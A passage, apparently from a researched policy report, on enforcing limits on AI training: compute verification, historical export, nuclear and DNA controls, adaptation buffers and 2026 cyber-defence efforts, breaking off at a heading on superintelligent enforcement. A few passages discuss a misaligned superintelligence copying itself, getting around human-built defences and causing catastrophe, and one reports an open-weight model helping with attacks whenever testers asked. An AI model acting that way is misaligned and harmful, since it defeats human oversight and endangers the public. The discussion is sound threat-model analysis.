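Even monitoring technology that worked perfectly might reveal too much. In an August 2026 article for the national-security website War on the Rocks, Mark Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare their large training runs and let each other verify the declarations. Inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same information would show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks were and which sites did military work.

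Daley argues that attempts to solve this problem can make it worse. More access gives inspectors more certainty but exposes more secrets. Restricting access to protect those secrets leaves some uncertainty, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more inspections. Better AI tools help inspectors find violations, but also help them learn things they were not supposed to know. Even a series of simple reports on total chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A government also has to worry about what future AI systems could infer from records it hands over today.

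The 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban had a similar problem. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year, while the Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers partly reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty was acceptable. The two countries eventually signed a treaty that did not ban underground tests.

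Daley proposes designing inspections so that both sides can separate evidence of compliance from everything else. The inspected country should be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He considers this approach unproven against a hostile state.

Barnett is more hopeful and points out that the United States and the Soviet Union later accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. But the AI problem is probably harder, because the same chips can do commercial, scientific and military work within minutes of each other. Daley's example also concerns an agreement that only gives each side warning. A ban would give a violator more to gain, so both sides would presumably want more certainty. Talks between the United States and China are much less ambitious. The dialogue and incident channel they announced in September 2026 include no verification or enforcement,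 according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

Under a ban, companies might have less reason to hide their training methods, because nobody could legally train a larger model. Military secrets would remain, however, and governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into classified data centres even if nothing forbidden is inside. Barnett suggests monitoring these sites through satellite images, power records and purchase histories, although this evidence would be weaker than an inspection.

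### Personal computers

Scher and colleagues at MIRI write that if algorithms kept improving 3× a year, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. They say it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and that doing so would be morally undesirable even if it worked. They give this as one of their main reasons for restricting research.

In the earlier example, a single H100 would be enough after roughly five to ten years, and a gaming computer somewhat later. Such a computer would use less electricity than many household heaters and need no internet connection, so investigators could detect little from outside.

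Governments would have to require monitoring software on every sufficiently fast computer, or make manufacturers build restrictions into the chips. They would also have to stop people from removing these controls or using older machines without them. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2023 were high-end AI chips for data centres. Rules limited to those chips affect few people directly, but extending them to personal computers would affect almost everyone.

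Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement could help an authoritarian government. They answer that unrestricted development carries a greater risk of tyranny, because an aligned superintelligence could give enormous power to one to ten people. They would limit the inspectors' powers, put several countries in control and make the system as transparent as possible. That is a reasonable defence of monitoring data centres, but it would be much less convincing if the agreement had to cover every home.

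### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a similar problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. One of his examples is a world where anyone could make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a source of electricity. Luckily, nuclear weapons turned out to need materials difficult to produce.

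Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technological development, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it changes how it governs itself. At present, states cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, and the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so much that some would use a destructive technology even if it harmed them too.

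A simple calculation illustrates why the number of people with access matters so much. If *N* people can each cause a disaster, and each independently has a probability *p* of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each person with access has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the total chance that year is about one in 100,000 when ten people have access. When ten million people have access, disaster is almost certain. Even if police stopped 99 percent of the attempts, the chance would still be nearly 10 percent every year. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, someone could also cause a disaster unintentionally, through curiosity or overconfidence.

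Bostrom therefore asks what nearly perfect prevention would require. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI systems examine the recordings and alert human officers to suspicious activity, and the officers can intervene within minutes. Bostrom presents this as a possibility to consider, not a policy to adopt now. He acknowledges that a government could abuse such a system, and that merely building one creates a danger. But he argues that if the world drew a black ball of this kind, extreme surveillance might be the only way to survive.

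One objection is that the surveillance could itself cause a catastrophe. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a worldwide totalitarian government would be a catastrophic risk, and that new technology could help it last. Citizens under total surveillance could not organise against such a government, and no free country would remain to compete with it. A society that accepted such surveillance to avoid a small risk of extinction might therefore have made a bad trade.

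Other critics, including the researchers Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, question the assumption that technological development is hard to stop. Dangerous technologies usually begin in a small number of well-funded organisations, and regulating those should be easier than watching billions of people. Bostrom discusses restricting technology but doubts it could work as a general solution. For AI, the objection is strong while training takes large clusters, but it would be much weaker once the necessary methods were public and a home computer was enough.

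The hypothesis also doesn't show that AI is a black ball. People who think societies can adapt to widely available AI have no reason to accept home surveillance. But anyone who thinks one careless user could destroy the world has a strong reason to keep AI from becoming cheap enough for such a user to run, because by then the only alternative to leaving it uncontrolled might be surveillance that barely works.

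## What happened to earlier controls when the technology became cheaper?

Governments have tried before to control technologies that kept getting cheaper or easier to hide. Once buyers can reach a limit, a government can relax it, monitor more widely or find cheaper ways to detect violations. Efforts to control supercomputers, uranium enrichment, nuclear tests and synthetic DNA have between them included all three responses, with very different results.

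### Supercomputer exports

The United States restricted exports of powerful computers because they could help other countries design nuclear weapons and run military operations. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) trace the history of these controls in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress. The rules measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1992 any computer above 195 MTOPS needed an export licence. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

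The government responded mainly by raising the limit. From 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers by risk. The table shows the speed above which civilian buyers in the third tier, which included China, Russia and India, needed a licence.

| Date of the change | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
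| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, and the whole increase came in the last two and a half. The government based the limit on what it thought it could enforce, and did not argue that faster computers had become less useful to weapons designers. The official notice in the Federal Register (2000) called 28,000 MTOPS a "realistic and enforceable control level" because computers up to that speed were so widely available.

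Even the higher limit was easy to evade. Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), judged the system ineffective because buyers could link many uncontrolled computers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time. A research centre in India already had such a cluster. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory said these clusters were harder to operate than to build, because staff had to do by hand much of what a supercomputer's software did automatically.

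Officials also raised the limit before they had to. They justified the increase to 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would soon be common. Only one of the ten companies GAO surveyed had such a server, according to IT World Canada. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis.

Congress meanwhile tried to widen the monitoring with a 1997 law that required officials to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it reached a third-tier country. By January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some for computers no longer fast enough for the rules to cover. McLoughlin and Fergusson also report that China had refused access to some advanced machines. Russia's main nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 16 IBM computers despite American refusals, and moving them to a commercial computing centre took two years of negotiations.

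Outside reviewers mostly wanted a different system. A 1995 study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments concluded that MTOPS was a poor measure. In 2001 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that no measure of speed would work and that the controls should be dropped. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, preferred to control software. The exporting countries still kept a speed limit, and in December 2005 they adopted a new measure for it, counted in trillions of operations per second.

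This is a discouraging precedent for compute limits, but the circumstances were different. Those clusters used the same processors as ordinary office computers, and Japan's NEC could sell supercomputers too, whereas advanced AI chips are still specialised products from very few factories. Computing power was also never the main obstacle to building a bomb. Engineers designed the first ones with slide rules, and simulating a nuclear explosion well requires secret data from real tests.

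The limit also had a different purpose. The United States wanted to stay ahead, so it could raise the limit and still keep its fastest machines from rivals. A ban on dangerous AI must lower its threshold as algorithms improve, so governments that copied the American practice of matching the limit to the market would be raising it when they needed to lower it.

### Uranium enrichment

Nuclear controls are a better model for a ban, because governments did not relax the limit when the technology improved. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains an explosive chain reaction, and a bomb normally needs around 90 percent. The American wartime project enriched uranium partly by gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was one of the largest buildings in the world and used an enormous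 amount of electricity. Gas centrifuges, which spin the gas to separate the atoms, need about a fiftieth of the electricity for the same work. A state can put them underground or in an ordinary-looking hall.

The centrifuge spread partly through theft. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German enrichment company. He went home in 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers, and his work helped Pakistan build the weapons it tested in 1998. From the late 1980s his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme two months later. Libya had bought designs and thousands of components but had never built a working enrichment plant.

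Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected the sites it declared. But after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret uranium enrichment programme. It relied mainly on calutrons, electromagnetic machines that the United States had abandoned after the 1940s because they were so inefficient, but Iraq was willing to pay the extra cost. AI developers who valued secrecy more than cost might likewise use old chips that no company would still want for training.

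The IAEA's members responded by widening the monitoring. In May 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that each state can choose to accept. States that accept it must declare much more, including their uranium mines, enrichment research and production of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, often with only a day's notice. They also gained a cheaper way to detect violations, which is to wipe dust from surfaces and check it for microscopic particles of enriched uranium. Such samples helped reveal undeclared work in Iran in 2003.

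More than 140 states have brought the IAEA's Additional Protocol into force, but the most worrying states can stay out or leave. Iran applied it twice without ratifying it and stopped both times. North Korea never accepted it, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Ten states have built nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has them. Nine still have them, since South Africa dismantled its own. India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea built theirs after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. This is a much better result than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Controls on technology deserve only part of the credit. Many states could have built a bomb but preferred an American security guarantee or decided that they were safer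 without nuclear weapons.

Whether that record counts as success depends on how much harm a violation would do. The world has survived four new nuclear powers in over half a century. If the researchers at MIRI are right that a single misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, an AI ban with the same record would have failed.

Nuclear inspectors also benefit from a physical constraint that has no parallel in AI. Producing a given quantity and purity of enriched uranium takes an almost fixed amount of separative work, a measure of the effort needed to concentrate uranium-235. Separative work is the equivalent of the computation needed to train a model. The centrifuge made each unit of it cheaper, as a better chip does for computation, but no algorithm can cut the work needed for a kilogram of bomb material to a tenth. In AI, better algorithms reduce the amount of computation needed,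 and this is the part of the cost that falls fastest.

### Nuclear test bans

Detection can also improve faster than evasion. In 1958 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Underground tests were the hardest to monitor. The experts recommended a network of 160 to 170 monitoring posts and expected it to distinguish 90 percent of earthquakes from explosions of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the unidentified events.

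New American data then made the problem look much worse. In 1959 an Air Force seismologist, Carl Romney, testified that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) puts the true number at about zero. Romney had greatly overestimated the number of earthquakes and underestimated what a good network could detect.

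He had also used the wrong relation between the size of an explosion and its seismic magnitude. Seismologists estimate magnitude *m* from the yield *Y* in kilotons with a formula of the form

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

In 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union were both willing to ban underground nuclear tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, though they disagreed about inspections and smaller tests. The Americans related magnitude to yield by the formula magnitude = *a* + *b* log₁₀(yield in kilotons). They took *a* to be 3.9 and *b* to be 2/3, so a magnitude of 4.75 meant about 19 kilotons. Later measurements gave 3.92 and 0.81 for the Nevada test site, which makes it about 10 kilotons. At the main Soviet test site, where the rock transmits seismic waves better, the values were 4.45 and 0.75, and the same magnitude meant only 2.5 kilotons. Without anyone knowing it, the ban would have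 been several times stricter on the Soviet Union than the Americans thought.

The dispute over inspections narrowed as the science improved. The United States had asked for 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, but by late 1962 it was asking for eight to ten. In February 1963, according to Time, it came down to seven, while the Soviet Union offered two or three. These numbers were largely political, but the American number fell partly because new research found far fewer Soviet earthquakes that inspectors might need to check.

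The smaller gap did not lead to a complete ban. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Khrushchev refused all inspections when the final talks opened in July 1963, even the few he had offered before. Kennedy would probably have struggled to get a complete ban through the Senate anyway. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal, and over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 of them.

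By the late 1960s seismologists could tell explosions from earthquakes, as the United States had wanted in 1963. The most important discovery was that explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes whose other waves are equally strong. One study of more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions found that most of the earthquakes produced surface waves five to ten times larger than the largest from the explosions. More funding also helped. An expert panel persuaded the American government to increase its support for basic seismology roughly 25-fold, from about $0.7 million a year before 1960.

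Today's monitoring network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT, or 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb, and it detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, according to the CTBTO (2026), which runs the network. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which American scientists feared in 1959 could weaken the signal 300-fold. But according to the National Academies, a country in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would now have to keep even a perfectly muffled test below one kiloton to have a 90 percent chance of escaping detection.

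Very small nuclear tests are still hard to identify. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that in February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test in June 2020 with a magnitude of about 2.75. The monitoring network had recorded two events 12 seconds apart, but they were far too small to establish their cause from its data alone. An inspection might settle such a dispute. According to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), unhindered inspectors who know roughly where to look would probably find evidence of most explosions above 100 tonnes. But countries can request inspections only once the comprehensive test ban, which negotiators finished in 1996, enters into force. That requires ratification by 44 specific countries, and nine of them have still not ratified it, according to a CTBTO statement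 (2026).

The case for optimism about AI is that experts judged the detection of nuclear tests too early and with too little data. By the 1958 conference, there had been only one contained underground nuclear explosion. Estimates of how well inspectors could find a hidden cluster of chips are based on similarly little evidence, such as a single test of satellite images. Governments could cheaply improve these estimates by hiding practice clusters and asking their own investigators to find them.

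Nuclear tests became easier to detect as instruments improved, but the signal from an AI project will probably get weaker as algorithms improve. A five-kiloton explosion releases the same energy however clever the bomb's designer is, whereas a training run that is ten times more efficient uses a tenth of the chips and electricity. Sensors for AI would have to improve as fast as the algorithms just to remain as effective. A test ban also leaves a gap that would be unacceptable in an AI treaty, since a state can build a simple bomb without testing the design, as the United States did with the one it dropped on Hiroshima.

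### DNA synthesis

Companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send them. A synthetic gene cost around $10 per base, or letter of the genetic code, in 2000 and less than ten cents per base by the late 2010s. Most customers do ordinary research, but some viruses are so dangerous that a stranger should not be able to order their DNA. In 2018 Canadian scientists described how they had reconstructed horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from commercially bought DNA for about $100,000.

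The main control on gene synthesis is voluntary. Several large suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 and agreed to compare every gene order with a database of dangerous organisms and to check who the customer is. Its members claim to cover about 80 percent of the market. In 2010, US government guidance recommended screening orders of at least 200 bases. As it became easier to assemble a gene from shorter pieces, the government revised its guidance in 2023 to recommend screening orders of at least 50 bases from October 2026. This is the only one of the four cases in which a controller lowered a numerical limit because the technology had improved.

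Little has compelled suppliers to meet the tighter standard. The Biden administration decided in 2024 that federally funded researchers should buy only from suppliers that screen orders, but in May 2025 the Trump administration ordered officials to revise or replace that policy. Screening also misses some dangerous orders. When researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus in 2023, 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. Microsoft researchers later found that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. After suppliers updated the software, it caught most of the redesigned versions but not all.

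Falling prices make screening relatively more expensive. If an expert's hour-long review of a suspicious order costs $100, that is 1 percent of the price of a 1,000-base gene at $10 a base. At ten cents a base, the review costs as much as the gene. Suppliers that screen carefully are then at a cost disadvantage to those that don't, unless the law requires everyone to screen. Companies that sell access to AI models face the same pressure, because human review costs about the same however cheap the model's answers become.

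Benchtop machines could remove the need for a DNA supplier by letting laboratories make their own DNA, though so far mostly in short pieces that the user has to join together. Under the 2023 guidance, manufacturers should therefore build screening into the machines and know who their customers are. This resembles the proposals for AI chips that enforce limits themselves, and owners could tamper with either. But DNA machines also need a steady supply of chemicals, which gives the manufacturer some continuing control, while an AI chip needs only electricity.

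No one is known to have carried out an attack with synthetic DNA. That is only weak evidence that screening works, because probably very few people have tried, and producing a virus from the right DNA still takes skill, equipment and usually many attempts. War on the Rocks cites research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain that biology is hard to inspect because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. AI chips also have many uses, but someone who copies a capable AI model gets much of the necessary skill along with it.

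### Speed and copying

None of these technologies became cheaper as quickly as AI seems to be doing. The price of synthetic genes fell by a factor of about 1.3 a year. The export limit for computers rose by a factor of about 1.7 a year between 1996 and 2002, and even that was too fast for inspectors to keep their list of machines up to date. The computation needed to match an existing AI model may be falling by a factor of 10 a year.

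International institutions have been slow to strengthen controls after a failure. After inspectors discovered Iraq's nuclear weapons programme in 1991, the IAEA's members took six years to approve the Additional Protocol, and many states took far longer to adopt it. Over six years, the computation needed for a dangerous model would fall about 700-fold if it fell threefold each year, and a million-fold if it fell tenfold each year. An AI treaty that had to be renegotiated in the same way after its first serious failure would probably be strengthened too late, so it would need to include the power to tighten its rules from the start.

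The most fundamental difference is that software, unlike fissile material, can be copied. Khan could copy centrifuge designs, but Pakistan still had to build the machines, learn to run them and enrich every kilogram of uranium, and Libya failed even though it had the designs. A state that makes a bomb doesn't give its neighbours one, and inspectors who miss one violator can still stop the next. DNA falls somewhere in between, because anyone can download the genome of a dangerous virus, but turning it into a virus takes laboratory work each time.

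A trained model needs no such work once its developer has published the weights. Until then, controls on chips can imitate nuclear controls. Afterwards, inspectors would be looking for copies of a file, and in none of the four histories did a government successfully control a file.

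## Could defences make lasting limits unnecessary?

Governments that cannot stop a model from spreading can still use the time before it spreads to make it less dangerous. A bank that has repaired its software has less to fear from a model that finds flaws in software. On this view, a limit on AI only has to delay a dangerous capability until society is ready for it, rather than last for decades.

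Some people also prefer this approach because permanent limits would be so burdensome. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* accepts that people will misuse AI, but notes that nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

### Who gets a dangerous capability first?

Falling costs help the leading developers as well as the followers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes an access effect, where more people can afford to train a model of a given quality, from a performance effect, where everyone, including the richest developer, can train a better model for the same money.

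Suppose a model with some dangerous capability costs $1 billion to train today, and chip performance per dollar improves by 37 percent a year. The table shows when a developer with each of three fixed budgets could first afford to train it.

| Training budget | Algorithms improve 3× a year | Algorithms improve 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Now | Now |
| $10 million | 3.3 years | 1.8 years |
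| $10,000 | 8.1 years | 4.4 years |

By the time the second developer can train this model, the first can train one that would have cost $100 billion at the start. The richest developers therefore tend to reach each dangerous capability first, and can use their better models to defend against everyone else's. But they have to notice the capability first, and Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, some dangers may become apparent only after a model is widely available.

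The example assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone learns new methods at once. Leading companies have increased their spending faster than others and kept some methods secret, which lengthens their lead. More importantly, the example also assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. Someone with $10,000 doesn't have to wait eight years if another developer publishes the weights of an equivalent model after about six months, as has happened recently. For people with small budgets, the publication of weights shortens the wait far more than falling training costs do.

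### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls this interval an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It begins when a capability first appears in a frontier model, or when developers can clearly see it coming, and ends when the capability is widely available. Toner was responding to people who want to permanently prevent the spread of AI that terrorists could misuse.

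Toner thinks it is impossible to keep restricting a fixed AI capability, such as helping a novice to make smallpox, because it gets cheaper every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land.

Toner still supports limited controls that lengthen the buffer, such as a delay of months or years before equivalent open-weight models appear. Better forecasts also lengthen it, because defenders can start earlier. Defenders could use the time to teach operators of critical infrastructure about new kinds of attack, build the best models' capabilities into common security software, and stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic. Toner is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity, and offers these measures only as examples.

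Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, sort defensive measures by the stage at which they interrupt an attack. Take criminals who use a model to write convincing emails that trick employees into giving them access to a company's files. The company can avoid some attacks by keeping its employees' contact details private. It can defend against others by training staff and by requiring several people to approve access to sensitive files. It can also reduce the damage from a successful theft, for example by storing false documents among the real ones. The three kinds of measure multiply:

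expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

If society halves all three, it offsets an eightfold rise in the number of people who can attack. No single measure has to be perfect, whereas one leaked copy can defeat a ban on a model. But if a single successful attack would be a catastrophe, reducing the expected harm to an eighth may not be nearly enough.

Buffers can also overlap. If a new dangerous capability appears every four months and society needs 18 months to adapt to each, it must adapt to four or five at once. Toner is pessimistic about how society would cope if several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical turmoil.

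### The head start in 2026

The first large test of this idea came in cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but withheld it from the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

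Fixing other people's software was much slower. Anthropic had also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. It expected nearly 3,900 of the serious flaws the model reported to be real. It had told the maintainers about roughly 530, and they had fixed 75, or about 2 percent of the expected total. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

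These figures make the effort look somewhat worse than it was. Maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many still had time left. Companies also fixed flaws in their own code faster. Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available model to fix more than 2,100 in three weeks. But finding flaws was no longer the main constraint, and a better model would not by itself give volunteers more time to check and release repairs.

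In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. The first 200 organisations were unusually important, but they made up at most about 0.2 percent of that number.

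How long the head start lasted depends on what counts as catching up. Another closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, matched part of the capability within months. It became the second model to complete one of the British government's simulated multi-stage attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Open-weight models later came close on some tasks. The Russian technology site the-geek.ru describes a test on simulated company networks in which a downloadable DeepSeek model completed 73 percent of the tasks and OpenAI's best cyber model, available only to trusted partners, completed 81 percent. An attack with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 with GPT-6-Sol, another OpenAI model.

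Open-weight models did worse at turning flaws into working attacks. According to *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* in The Decoder, Moonshot's Kimi K3 could not complete the hardest levels of a test that used 41 flaws in Google's Chrome browser, but it helped with attacks whenever the testers asked. In December, 80,000 Hours still thought a Chinese equivalent of Mythos was some months away. Defenders therefore seem to have had about half a year before many of these skills became available to everyone, and more than eight months for the most difficult ones.

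That was enough time to repair some of the most important software but not the rest. In late October 2026, companies and researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to speak of "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise. Emergency teams were under strain, but to Lambert the system seemed to be working. Defenders often find a flaw before anyone exploits it, so the disclosures don't show that the head start failed. But nearly seven months after the head start began, defenders were still finding critical flaws faster than they could comfortably handle.

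In the long run, defenders may have the advantage in software. A company can write a repair once and send it to every customer, and have a model check new programs before release. If defenders use a strong model first and fix everything it finds, an attacker with a weaker model should find little. Hospitals and factories with old machines that are hard to update will take longer to benefit. For most cyberattacks, a temporary limit followed by better defences looks like a reasonable substitute for a permanent one, but a six-month limit is probably too short.

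### Does the leader's advantage last?

Using the best models for defence works only while they are better than the attackers' models. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that this advantage will eventually shrink however much the leader spends. It compares a small developer that always spends $1,000 on a training run with a large one whose spending starts at $1,000 and grows about 3.6-fold each year. Both benefit equally from better chips and algorithms.

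They measure quality by loss, a model's error in predicting text, and relate it to training compute *C* by

loss = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here *C* also counts the savings from better algorithms. Even a perfect model would have a loss of 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. As both developers approach that floor, extra compute makes less difference. With chips improving 1.4× a year and algorithms 2.8×, the gap between the two developers peaks after just over three years. After ten years, the large developer spends about $340 million on a run, 340,000 times as much as the small one, but the gap is less than half its peak.

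The timing is uncertain. The gap would peak after about ten years under an older estimate of how quickly loss falls. The evidence from real models is mixed. The best cheap models have come much closer to the best models overall, but among models of a fixed size, the gap looks constant or even growing. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their argument applies to models that learn by reinforcement or from their own data, as frontier models increasingly do.

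A tiny difference in loss can also matter a lot. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up whose team includes all three of the earlier paper's authors, proves that the small developer always catches up on a measure with a maximum, such as a percentage score. On a measure without a maximum, the gap closes only if the score grows extremely slowly, more slowly than log log *C*.

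Suppose one model makes a mistake in one step out of 1,000, and a better model in one out of 10,000. On a task of ten steps, they succeed 99.0 and 99.9 percent of the time, so the better model hardly seems worth paying for. But if a task of *n* steps requires every step to be right, the longest task at which a model succeeds half the time has

*n* ≈ ln 2 / (error rate per step)

steps. That is about 690 steps for the first model and 6,900 for the second.

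Some dangerous capabilities have a threshold beyond which improvement may add little, such as reliably guiding a novice through making a weapon. Small developers will eventually cross that threshold, so Fogelson and colleagues conclude that restrictions on compute can only delay them. Other capabilities have no obvious maximum, such as the ability to target many computers or adapt an attack quickly to its victims. In these areas, a defender with more compute may stay ahead for good. Pilz and colleagues point out that even when models are equally good, the side with more chips can run more copies.

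A ban on frontier training would remove part of this advantage, because the leaders' models would stop improving while followers caught up. But the leaders would also stop creating new dangers, so defenders could concentrate on existing capabilities. For software, defenders might well be better off overall, especially if companies could keep using their chips to find and fix flaws.

### When attack is easier than defence

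A better model may not help much in areas where attack is inherently easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxic agent that someone develops with a fairly weak model. Even a much better model might not easily find a cure.

An engineered pandemic would also leave little time. If infections double every four days, 100 cases become about 100 million in 80 days. Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. A good model might shorten the design stage to hours, but people would still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to billions of others.

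Defence also costs much more than attack. The Canadian scientists who reconstructed horsepox spent about $100,000. If a good respirator costs $20, one for each of the world's eight billion people would cost $160 billion, or 1.6 million times as much. Governments have far more money than terrorists, so this difference doesn't make defence hopeless. Respirators work against new viruses, and most of this preparation would help in a natural pandemic too. But people need to have the equipment before an outbreak and wear it at the right time, and even a good response would probably come too late for many of them.

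Defences against pandemics can therefore greatly reduce the need for limits, but they can't yet replace them. Building early warning systems, stockpiles and vaccine factories takes years, and DNA suppliers still don't screen every order. Until that work is done, a gap of six months between a dangerous model and a downloadable copy is far too short. If even good defences weren't enough, the choice would again be between lasting limits and the kind of surveillance that Bostrom describes.

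Some defences are themselves intrusive. Pilz and colleagues note that protecting people from manipulation by AI might require monitoring their private messages. A system that blocks cyberattacks automatically may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval, which creates new risks if it makes mistakes or someone takes control of it.

### When the model itself is the danger

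An adaptation buffer helps only if the first developer can control what it has built. If the first superintelligence is misaligned, the danger begins with the company that was supposed to help everyone else defend themselves, and there may be no time to prepare. Toner explicitly excludes this danger from her argument. She points out that societies have often adapted to new weapons in the hands of criminals but have no experience with machines more capable than people.

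If the most advanced models are hard to control, they are also hard to use for defence. A responsible company might recognise the problem and refuse to deploy its model, but as costs fell, others could build one like it.

How bad that would be depends on what one such model could do. Fogelson and colleagues explain that if many aligned systems could together contain a misaligned one, safety would depend mostly on the average system, and spreading AI widely might make the world safer. But if a single misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, the worst system would matter most, and every additional developer would add to the risk. Nobody has tested either view on systems more capable than people.

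Ordinary defences would still help somewhat. Secure computers would make it harder for a moderately capable misaligned model to copy itself or steal money, and DNA screening would apply to its orders too. These measures might contain early failures and give people time to learn from them. But there is little reason to expect them to stop a model that is better than humans at every cognitive task, including getting around defences that humans designed.

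Preparing for superintelligence mainly means solving alignment, and nobody knows how long that will take. A limit would have to last until someone solved it, and then for as long as anyone could build a misaligned system that others couldn't contain. Better software and more respirators would not shorten that period much, though an aligned superintelligence working for the defenders might.

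## Must an aligned superintelligence take over the enforcement?

Someone who expects human inspectors and ordinary defences to fail eventually may conclude that only an aligned superintelligence can enforce a lasting limit on AI.

### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The cost of building a dangerous AI will keep falling until a great many people can afford it.
2. Human institutions can't watch that many people permanently, at least not at a price anyone would accept.
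3. An aligned superintelligence could.

If all three are true and there is no other way to enforce it, a permanent limit needs an aligned superintelligence. Some supporters conclude that a responsible country or company should build one as fast as it can, but that also requires that the limit would fail before researchers had time to solve alignment. If human inspectors can enforce the limit for 30 years and alignment research takes 20, nobody has to hurry.

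### Where the idea comes from

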